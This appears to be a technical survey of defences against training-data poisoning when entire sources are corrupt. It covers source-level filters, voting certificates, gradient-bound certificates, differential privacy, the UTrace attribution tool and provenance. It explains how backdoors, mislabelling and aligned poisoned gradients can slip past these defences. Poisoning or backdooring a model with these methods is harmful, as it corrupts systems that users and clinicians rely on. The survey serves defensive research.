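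The formula applies when the attacker's sources are fixed in advance. If the attacker can inspect all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, the proof replaces α in the second term with its fourth root. The total for ten sources then rises from 0.014 to 0.028, which is still below 0.032. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that the fourth root comes from their method of proof and that the true value is lower.

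### Why more sources are not enough

The last two rows of the table both describe a million records, a tenth of them from corrupt sources. The error is about three times larger with 1,000 sources of 1,000 records each than with ten sources of 100,000 records each. If the corrupt fraction stays the same, adding sources reduces only the first term and leaves α/√r unchanged.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 contributors are corrupt, everyone sends 1,000 photographs, and an extremely rare animal appears in one photograph in 20,000. The 900 honest contributors have about 45 photographs of it, nearly all from different people. The attacker has 45 corrupt accounts each send one photograph of the animal with the wrong label. The company now sees about 45 contributors using each label, and all of them look normal. With ten times as many contributors and the same fraction corrupt, it would see about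 450 using each label.

If the original contributors each sent 100,000 photographs instead, nearly every honest contributor would send several of the animal. About 900 honest contributors would then outvote the 100 dishonest ones.

Konstantinov and colleagues prove that an attacker can force an error of order α/r on some learning problem, however many sources there are. This minimum is far below the error bound their filter guarantees. For α = 0.1 and r = 1,000, the proven minimum is about one in 80,000, while the attacker's term in the filter's bound is about one in 300. These two results alone don't show how much of the gap a better learner could close.

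If the number of corrupt sources stays fixed while honest ones join, α falls and the attacker's effect fades. But on an open channel, the attacker can keep adding sources too.

The guarantee also concerns average error, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor. Suppose the corrupt contributor puts a small sticker on ten of its 1,000 photographs and mislabels those ten. A rule that ignores the sticker gets only 1% of them wrong, so the source can easily pass a 5-point threshold. Once it does, no honest photograph contradicts the ten poisoned ones. Larger submissions would tighten the threshold, but the ten poisoned photographs would also be a smaller share of the attacker's submission.

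### Participants who send updates instead of data

In federated learning, computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it might send anything. Robust methods replace the average of the participants' gradients with something like a median.

Konstantinov and colleagues compare their result with rates that two other teams proved for such methods in 2018. Those rates have the same two terms plus a third of order 1/r, which would add 0.001 in the ten-source example. The methods are practical algorithms, but their proofs need conditions such as a smooth loss. The filter's guarantee covers a much wider range of models because it does not account for computing time. A Byzantine participant can change its false message in every round of training, whereas a corrupt source in the filter's setting submits one dataset.

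*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) studies training without a central server, in which each participant requests updates from a random selection of the others. This selection can by chance contain a larger share of attackers than the whole network, so the method is designed for a share that the selection is very unlikely to exceed. In tests on two image collections with up to 20% of participants corrupt, the method was about as accurate as those in which every participant contacts all the others, with far less communication.

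### Estimating shares from untrusted batches

Source labels can also protect a statistical estimate. In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017), Qiao and Valiant consider a learner that estimates how common each of several categories is, such as the share of patients with each side effect. Each source sends one batch of records, and a fraction α of the batches may be false.

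Suppose half of all patients report nausea, and an attacker wants the data to look as if 51% do. If the records are merged, the attacker needs to change only 1% of them. Now suppose the analyst keeps the hospitals separate and each reports on 100 patients. Honest hospitals will mostly report between 40 and 60 cases. If the true share were 51%, these counts would centre on 51 instead of 50, with the same spread. To produce that distribution, the attacker would have to replace about 8% of the hospitals' reports. With 10,000 patients per hospital, the share with nausea varies so little between honest hospitals that the attacker would have to replace about 68% of the reports.

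Qiao and Valiant showed that batches reduce the unavoidable error from order α to order α/√r. If a tenth of the sources are corrupt (α = 0.1) and each source sends 1,000 records (r = 1,000), the error falls from 10 percentage points to about 0.3, ignoring constants. Their algorithms were too slow for large problems because the running time grew exponentially with either the number of categories or the batch size. Jain and Orlitsky, in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019), came close to the same accuracy with a polynomial-time algorithm.

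The latest improvement is a polynomial-time method from Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*. Its error is of order α√(ln(1/α)/r), or about 0.5 percentage points in the same example. They also give versions that keep each person's whole batch private and still tolerate corrupt batches. They prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms cannot do substantially better, so the small gap between 0.3 and 0.5 may be unavoidable for a method with a practical running time.

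These guarantees need many sources. Kamath and colleagues' condition requires roughly k/(α² ln(1/α)) sources, where k is the number of categories. For 50 categories and α = 0.1, that is about 2,200 sources, ignoring constant factors. A developer collecting data from phones could meet this requirement, but a group of ten hospitals could not.

### When honest sources differ

Konstantinov and colleagues' filter treats disagreement as evidence of corruption, which is a problem if honest clinics serve different patients. Suppose the true average fall in blood pressure is 8 mmHg at nine clinics and 14 mmHg at a rural one, all of equal size, so the overall average is 8.6 mmHg. One of the nine is corrupt and can report any figure.

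A filter that tolerates only small differences will reject the rural clinic. The corrupt clinic has to report a value near 8 to pass, so the result is about 8.0, which is 0.6 too low. A filter loose enough to accept the rural clinic will also accept a false report of 14 from the corrupt one, making the result 9.2, which is 0.6 too high.

More records wouldn't fix either error. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, prove that this is a general limit. For an estimate made up of d numbers, averaged over all sources, they show that no method can guarantee an error below the order of

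√(d/(Nr)) + α/√r + √α × h

Here h measures how far the sources' true values typically lie from their average. The first two terms shrink as each source sends more records, but the third does not. For the ten clinics, h is 1.8 and the third term is 0.57, close to the example's error of 0.6. Tian and colleagues also give a practical method that matches this limit, up to logarithmic factors, under broad conditions.

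Work on untrusted batches has a similar result. If every honest source lies within a distance ω of the distribution the analyst wants, Kamath and colleagues' method has an additional error of order ω. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) had already proved a bound with the same kind of extra term. Small differences between hospitals therefore add only a small error, but the analyst can't remove it by collecting records from more patients of the same kinds.

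A hospital that wants an answer for its own patients can do better because it can fall back on its own data. In Tian and colleagues' analysis, a source's error for its own population need not exceed the order of √(d/r), the error it would get using only its own data. Other sources help only to the extent that they resemble it.

The same distinction explains Qiao's 2018 result that a learner can find a good classifier for each source but not one for all of them. Suppose one honest hospital treats a rare disease that no other honest hospital sees, and a corrupt hospital sends similar cases with the opposite diagnosis. The analyst can't tell which hospital is right, so a shared classifier may fail the honest one. A separate classifier trained on the honest hospital's records avoids this problem. Adding more sources doesn't remove the attacker's effect, even with separate classifiers. According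 to Konstantinov and colleagues, Qiao proved that the error can be of order αd/r, where d measures how flexible the classifier is.

Corrupt sources can also outnumber an honest minority. In a network of 100 hospitals with five children's hospitals and ten corrupt members, the corrupt ones could form their own group. A rule that accepts any group of at least five similar hospitals would then accept both groups. *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) addresses this problem by first filtering the participants and then sorting the remaining ones into groups.

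Some methods require less agreement between sources. *Defense via Consensus* counts two vendors as agreeing if their fine-tuning data teach the same behaviour, even in different words. Trusted records can also make up for the lack of an honest majority, and *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that a few may be enough even if most of the other data are corrupt. A hospital network might get such records by auditing a small random sample of patients itself.

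### Models with many parameters

*The poison of dimensionality* argues that in a model with many parameters, a few well-chosen poisoned records can outweigh a much larger number of honest ones, even if the training procedure limits each record's influence.

The proof covers linear and logistic regression on merged data. At each training step, every record produces a gradient, and the learner combines the gradients with either a clipped mean, which shortens any very long gradient, or a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Both methods prevent a single enormous gradient from dominating the result. But with D parameters, an honest gradient points in an almost random direction, with only about 1/√D of its length in the direction the model should move. Honest gradients therefore largely cancel, while the attacker can make all the poisoned ones point the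 same way. With H honest and P poisoned records, the attack succeeds when P is large compared with H/√D.

The exact theorem says that the attacker can choose any target model and make training stop there if

D ≥ 169 × H²/P²

With one poisoned record for every 100 honest ones, this means about 1.7 million parameters. The theorem shows that training would stay at the attacker's model if it got there, but not that it always gets there. It also assumes that honest records spread evenly in all directions, and it requires at least 6,272 × D × ln D honest records, or about 150 billion for 1.7 million parameters.

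The paper's experiments showed damage at a much smaller scale. Two poisoned gradients among 5,002 badly harmed a linear regression that used another standard defence, which discards the most extreme values of each coordinate. As the researchers added parameters, their models first improved and then got worse, and the best model size was smaller when there was more poison. The attack depends on control over the inputs as well as the labels. By the same argument, a vendor who can only change labels would do about √D times less harm per record.

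Separating the sources helps, but may not be enough. The learner can average each source's r gradients first and then combine the averages. Averaging cancels some of the randomness, so about √(r/D) of an honest source's gradient now points the right way. If H and P count sources instead of records, the attacker wins when P is large compared with H√(r/D), which happens when D is at least of order

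r × H²/P²

With nine honest sources and one corrupt source, this gives 81,000 parameters for 1,000 records per source and 8.1 million for 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the paper only conjectures this condition for separate sources, explaining why it seems likely but not proving it. The extension to neural networks is also informal.

This is consistent with the guarantee for the discrepancy filter, which fixes the type of model and then lets each source send more and more records. As r grows, the conjectured attack needs an ever larger model, so it eventually fails against any fixed model. The constants in the filter's simple formula also depend on the size of the model. In Konstantinov and colleagues' more detailed bound for a linear classifier with D parameters, the attacker's term is of order α√(D/r). With one corrupt source in ten and 1,000 records from each, this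 term reaches 1 at about 100,000 parameters, and the bound then guarantees nothing. That is close to the 81,000 parameters at which the conjectured attack would begin to work.

The weakness may lie partly in the methods used to combine the sources. Tian and colleagues study estimates of an average made up of d numbers. Honest sources fall about √(d/r) from the truth, each in its own direction. Corrupt sources can be just as far away without standing out, and they can all err in the same direction. Tian and colleagues prove that any method that scores each source and drops the worst ones can have an error of order α√(d/r). They include the discrepancy filter in this group, and their results suggest that the geometric median has the same weakness. When the honest sources are alike, the unavoidable error from the attacker is only α/√r. For an estimate made up of 400 numbers, the first error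 is 20 times the second.

Their own method looks for a direction in which the sources vary more than chance would explain, then removes sources that lie far out in that direction. Corrupt sources that all deviate in the same direction create this excess variation, even if none stands out alone. The method avoids the extra factor of √d in the attacker's term, but the honest sources must still supply enough records in total to estimate d numbers. The proof also requires a loss with a well-defined minimum and a starting point close to it, which a developer training a large neural network can't normally guarantee.

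## Which defences against training-time poisoning work when whole sources are corrupt?

Most defences against training-time poisoning are designed to handle a limited number of bad records in a single dataset. One corrupt source can supply thousands, so a defence that copes with 50 bad records may fail against it. Developers can sometimes fix this by redesigning the defence to tolerate a set number of corrupt sources rather than bad records.

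### Outlier filtering

A filter removes records that look different from the rest. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes filters that check for unusual patterns in each record's gradient or in the signals inside the network. Such filters depend on assumptions about clean data or the attack, usually that bad records are rare and stand out.

A corrupt source can violate both expectations. A thousand similar false records may look like an ordinary group. If one hospital supplies every scan of a rare disease, its records determine what counts as a normal scan of that disease.

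*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that doesn't assume a particular kind of attack. The test can provably recognise a poisoned dataset more often than guessing would. On two image collections, its error rates were within 1.2 percentage points of the best existing method's.

However, the test requires an earlier, clean delivery for comparison. It might catch a vendor that was hacked between two deliveries, but not one that cheated from the start. It could also raise a false alarm when a hospital's mix of patients changes.

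### One vote per source

In 2020, Levine and Feizi proposed a voting method called deep partition aggregation. The developer divides the records into separate parts, trains a model on each part and takes the majority answer. A poisoned record affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 50 models all label a photograph "dog", 24 bad records can at worst reduce the vote to 26 to 24, so the answer is certified to stay the same whatever those records contain.

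The certificate offers little protection if those records come from one large source. Suppose the developer assigns records to the 50 parts at random and a corrupt source sends 1,000. Each part receives about 20 of them, and the chance that any part receives none is less than one in ten million. Even a source with 50 records would reach about 32 parts, enough to overturn a unanimous vote.

If each source trains its own model instead, a corrupt source can change only one vote, however many records it sends. Suppose there are 11 sources and the vote is 9 to 2. Three corrupted sources can reduce this to 6 to 5, so the answer survives any three. Four can turn it into 5 to 6 if all four were in the majority and switch to the same alternative. In general, with a votes for the leading answer and b for the runner-up, the answer survives s corrupted sources if

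a − s > b + s

This also limits backdoors. If one contributor mislabels photographs that carry a small sticker, only that contributor's model learns to react to the sticker. But the certificate applies to a particular photograph, and adding a sticker changes the photograph, so some models trained on honest data might also misclassify it. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) therefore say in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* that voting methods of this kind cannot give guarantees against backdoor attacks.

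The models must also be independent of each other. If a vendor resells some of its records through another vendor, it can influence two votes. If all 11 models start from the same poisoned pretrained model, they may all have its flaws, and Esfandiari and colleagues cite work showing that further training cannot always remove them.

### The price in accuracy

A model trained on one source sees much less data than a model trained on all of them. Voting makes up for some of this loss, but a certificate needs a wide margin as well as a correct majority. The table assumes 11 models that choose between "dog" and "fox" and make mistakes independently. At least nine must be right for the vote to stay correct no matter which three sources are corrupted.

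| Accuracy of each model | Majority is right | At least nine are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.97% | 91% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 62% |
| 70% | 92.2% | 31% |

Small sources can therefore reduce the number of certified answers long before the majority becomes unreliable. Real models would probably do worse than the figures in this table, because they tend to fail on the same difficult photographs.

Differences between sources are harder to deal with. If only one of 11 hospitals treats children, its model may be the only one that can recognise a childhood disease, and the other ten can outvote it.

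A developer with many small sources can group them without splitting any source between groups. With 1,000 contributors in 50 groups of 20, and one model trained on each group, a corrupt contributor still affects only one vote, so 24 corrupt contributors cannot change a unanimous answer. However, someone who opens 25 false accounts could force a tie if each account is in a different group.

Sosnin and colleagues point out that the developer may also have to store thousands of models and run all of them for every prediction. This would be a much smaller problem with 11 hospitals.

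### Certificates computed through training

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), which calculates the range of parameters an attacker could produce, certifies a single model instead of a vote.

Training usually proceeds in batches, and the average gradient of each batch determines the next change to the parameters. Suppose an attacker can replace up to n of the b records in a batch with anything. One false record could have an enormous gradient, so the developer first clips every gradient to lie between −κ and κ. For each parameter, the largest possible average is then

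(sum of the b − n largest honest gradients + nκ) / b

The smallest possible average is the sum of the b − n smallest gradients minus nκ, divided by b.

Suppose all the honest gradients are 0.1, κ is 1 and 100 records may be false. In a batch of 10,000, the average must lie between 0.089 and 0.109. In a batch of 1,000, it could be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.19, so the developer can't tell whether the parameter will rise or fall. This uncertainty carries over to the next batch, where each honest gradient is also known only as a range.

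The calculation treats each parameter separately, as if the attacker could choose a different set of worst records for each one. This makes it fast, but the ranges it gives are often too wide. In a small test with 128 records, ten parameters and one flipped label, it took 2.2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 339.7. An exact method reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

Sosnin and colleagues also compared AGT with voting on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against an attacker who could flip labels. AGT took a few seconds, while training the 3,000 voting models took about 20 hours. But voting gave the stronger guarantee at every number of flipped labels they tested.

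A test on retinal scans more closely resembles adding a new supplier. The researchers trained a classifier to separate normal from abnormal scans, leaving out the rarest disease. They then fine-tuned its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease and might be poisoned. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. If one hospital had supplied all the scans of the rare disease, fine-tuning would have had no guaranteed benefit once about a fifth of that hospital's labels were wrong.

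AGT could cover whole sources if the developer controlled how many records from each source entered a batch. With 11 sources and batches of 1,100 records, the developer could take 100 from each source. One corrupt source would supply 100 records per batch, and Sosnin and colleagues' guarantee already holds for a stated number of changed records in every batch. But those 100 records are 9% of the batch, close to the 10% at which the guarantee for the retinal scans stopped being useful.

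The existing calculation would also be needlessly pessimistic, because it lets the attacker choose any 100 records in each batch, from any source. A source-level version could run the calculation once for each of the 11 sources, assuming that source is corrupt, and combine the results. Covering every combination of three corrupt sources would take 165 runs. With 1,000 sources, it would take about 166 million runs, so the developer would need a faster method.

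### Certificates from random samples

Voting can also use random samples of the training data instead of fixed parts. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) trains a model on each of many such samples, optionally with random noise added to the inputs and labels, and combines the models' predictions. It uses an f-divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to bound how much poisoning can change the distribution of the samples and therefore the combined prediction.

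Their method lets a developer state several limits at once, including the number of altered records, the size of each alteration and the size of any change to the input at test time. It can therefore cover backdoors. But it assumes that the attacker cannot add or delete records, so it doesn't cover a clinic that adds records for invented patients.

It also counts records, so it has the same problem as random parts. Suppose 11 sources send 1,000 records each and the developer draws 100 records at random for each model. A single bad record appears in about 1% of the samples, but a corrupt source contributes to more than 99.99% of them.

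If the developer drew three whole sources for each model instead, a given corrupt source would be in 27% of the samples and could change at most 27% of the votes. An answer that leads by more than 55 percentage points would therefore be safe. Rose and Oprea's framework allows different sampling rules, but someone would have to work out its guarantee for an attacker who controls a whole source.

### Attackers who react to the model

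Some developers keep updating a model with new data, such as user feedback, so an attacker can watch how the model changes before choosing the next false record. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates a limit on the long-run average damage that any such attacker can do to estimates of an average and to linear classifiers.

These defences assume that each new record has the same fixed probability of being false. That might be true of a crowd of users with a few dishonest members, but not of a vendor that delivers a thousand records at once.

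In a simple version of the clinic example, suppose an estimate starts at 8 mmHg and moves 1% of the way towards each new value. If a tenth of the records are false reports of 40, mixed in at random, the estimate settles around 11.2. If 100 false reports arrive in a row, it climbs to 28.3. Later honest records bring it down, but anyone who uses the estimate just after the delivery gets the wrong figure. Mixing the deliveries before the update would prevent the jump.

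### Differential privacy

Differential privacy usually works by adding random noise. It limits how much one person's data can affect a result, so it also limits the effect of one poisoned record. In its simplest form, changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. If a model has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake and ε is 0.1, one poisoned record can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%.

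For several bad records, the limits are multiplied together. Ten records can raise the chance to as much as 2.7%, and for 50 the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%. A guarantee for single records therefore offers little protection against a corrupt source.

The developer can instead apply the privacy guarantee to whole sources, but the noise must then be large enough to hide everything one source sent. Suppose ten clinics each report an average between 0 and 40 mmHg, and the analyst publishes the mean of the ten. One clinic can change this mean by up to 4 mmHg. With ε = 1, a standard method would add noise with a standard deviation of 5.7 mmHg, which would make a true fall of 8 mmHg hard to see. With 1,000 clinics, the standard deviation would be only 0.057 mmHg.

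Source-level privacy is therefore more practical for data from thousands of phones than for a small group of hospitals. Esfandiari and colleagues regard private training as one of the few defences that generalise well to different attacks, but they note that even the ordinary version currently produces less accurate models.

### Tracing a failure to its source

UTrace is a tool for finding out who caused a failure after training. Rose and colleagues designed it for private collaborative training, in which several data owners train a model together without showing one another their data. The servers compute on encrypted shares of the records, so nobody can check the records directly for false ones.

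UTrace starts when a user reports a misclassified input. It computes the gradient that would push the model towards this mistake and uses cosine similarity to compare it with the gradient of every training record. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. UTrace repeats this comparison for several saved versions of the model and combines the results into a score for each record.

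An owner might hide a few poisoned records among thousands of honest ones, so the average score across all the owner's records could look normal. UTrace therefore averages only the owner's highest scores. On CIFAR-10, averaging the 32 highest worked well against several attacks.

Camel, an earlier method, approximately removes the influence of one owner at a time from the model and checks whether the mistake disappears. If two owners supplied the same poison, the mistake may remain when only one owner's influence is removed. UTrace avoids this problem because it uses each record's similarity to the mistake, which doesn't depend on how many other copies exist.

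Rose and colleagues tested UTrace on CIFAR-10 with ten data owners, one to four of them malicious. The table shows the share of malicious owners that UTrace accused. It wrongly accused at most 0.1% of honest owners.

| Attack | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with wrong labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Wrong labels for one group of images | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Gradient matching with correct labels | 50.0% | 0% |
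| Backdoor with correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% |

UTrace's ranking of owners was often more useful than its decisions about which owners to flag. In the gradient-matching attack, the top-ranked owner was always malicious, even when four owners shared the poison and UTrace flagged none of them. An investigator could therefore use the ranking to decide whom to audit first. A method based on removing owners' data did better than UTrace against the backdoor with correct labels, and identified 79.4% of malicious owners in tests with a single malicious owner.

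UTrace works only after someone notices a failure. By then, a backdoored model may already have approved a counterfeit or missed a disease. Rose and colleagues also assume that fewer than half of the owners are malicious and that the person reporting the mistake is honest, since a false report could incriminate an innocent owner.

A poisoned treatment effect would be even harder to trace this way, because there is no misclassified patient to start from. Even if UTrace finds the right dataset, its owner may have bought the false records from someone else.

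### Provenance, signatures and contracts

A provenance record lists where data came from and who handled it. A digital signature makes part of that history harder to fake, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the signed file.

Signatures are most useful against someone who controls the merging step, if each hospital signs its delivery and an independent person checks the signatures. The checker also needs a list of expected deliveries, because signatures don't reveal a missing file.

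A dishonest hospital can sign false records as easily as true ones, and so can an employee with access to its signing key or a hacker who has stolen it. Esfandiari and colleagues warn that standard security practices don't cover insiders or people who use false credentials. Someone who buys an expired web domain may not need to steal anything, because they now own the domain.

Signing every file would not have exposed the Op4G fraud, because a valid signature would only have confirmed which company had sent the survey answers, and Op4G's clients already knew that. They needed to know whether the people described in the records existed and had given those answers.

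A contract can help a client check a vendor's data if it gives the client the right to contact a random sample of respondents or inspect original medical files. It can also require the vendor to name its owners and say which records it bought from others. But a dishonest vendor may lie about both, so the client still has to carry out the checks.

Reliable provenance makes other defences more useful, even though it doesn't prove that records are true. Quotas and source-level votes both fail if an attacker can submit records under another source's name, and investigators need to know whose data caused a failure. Signed deliveries make source labels harder to forge.
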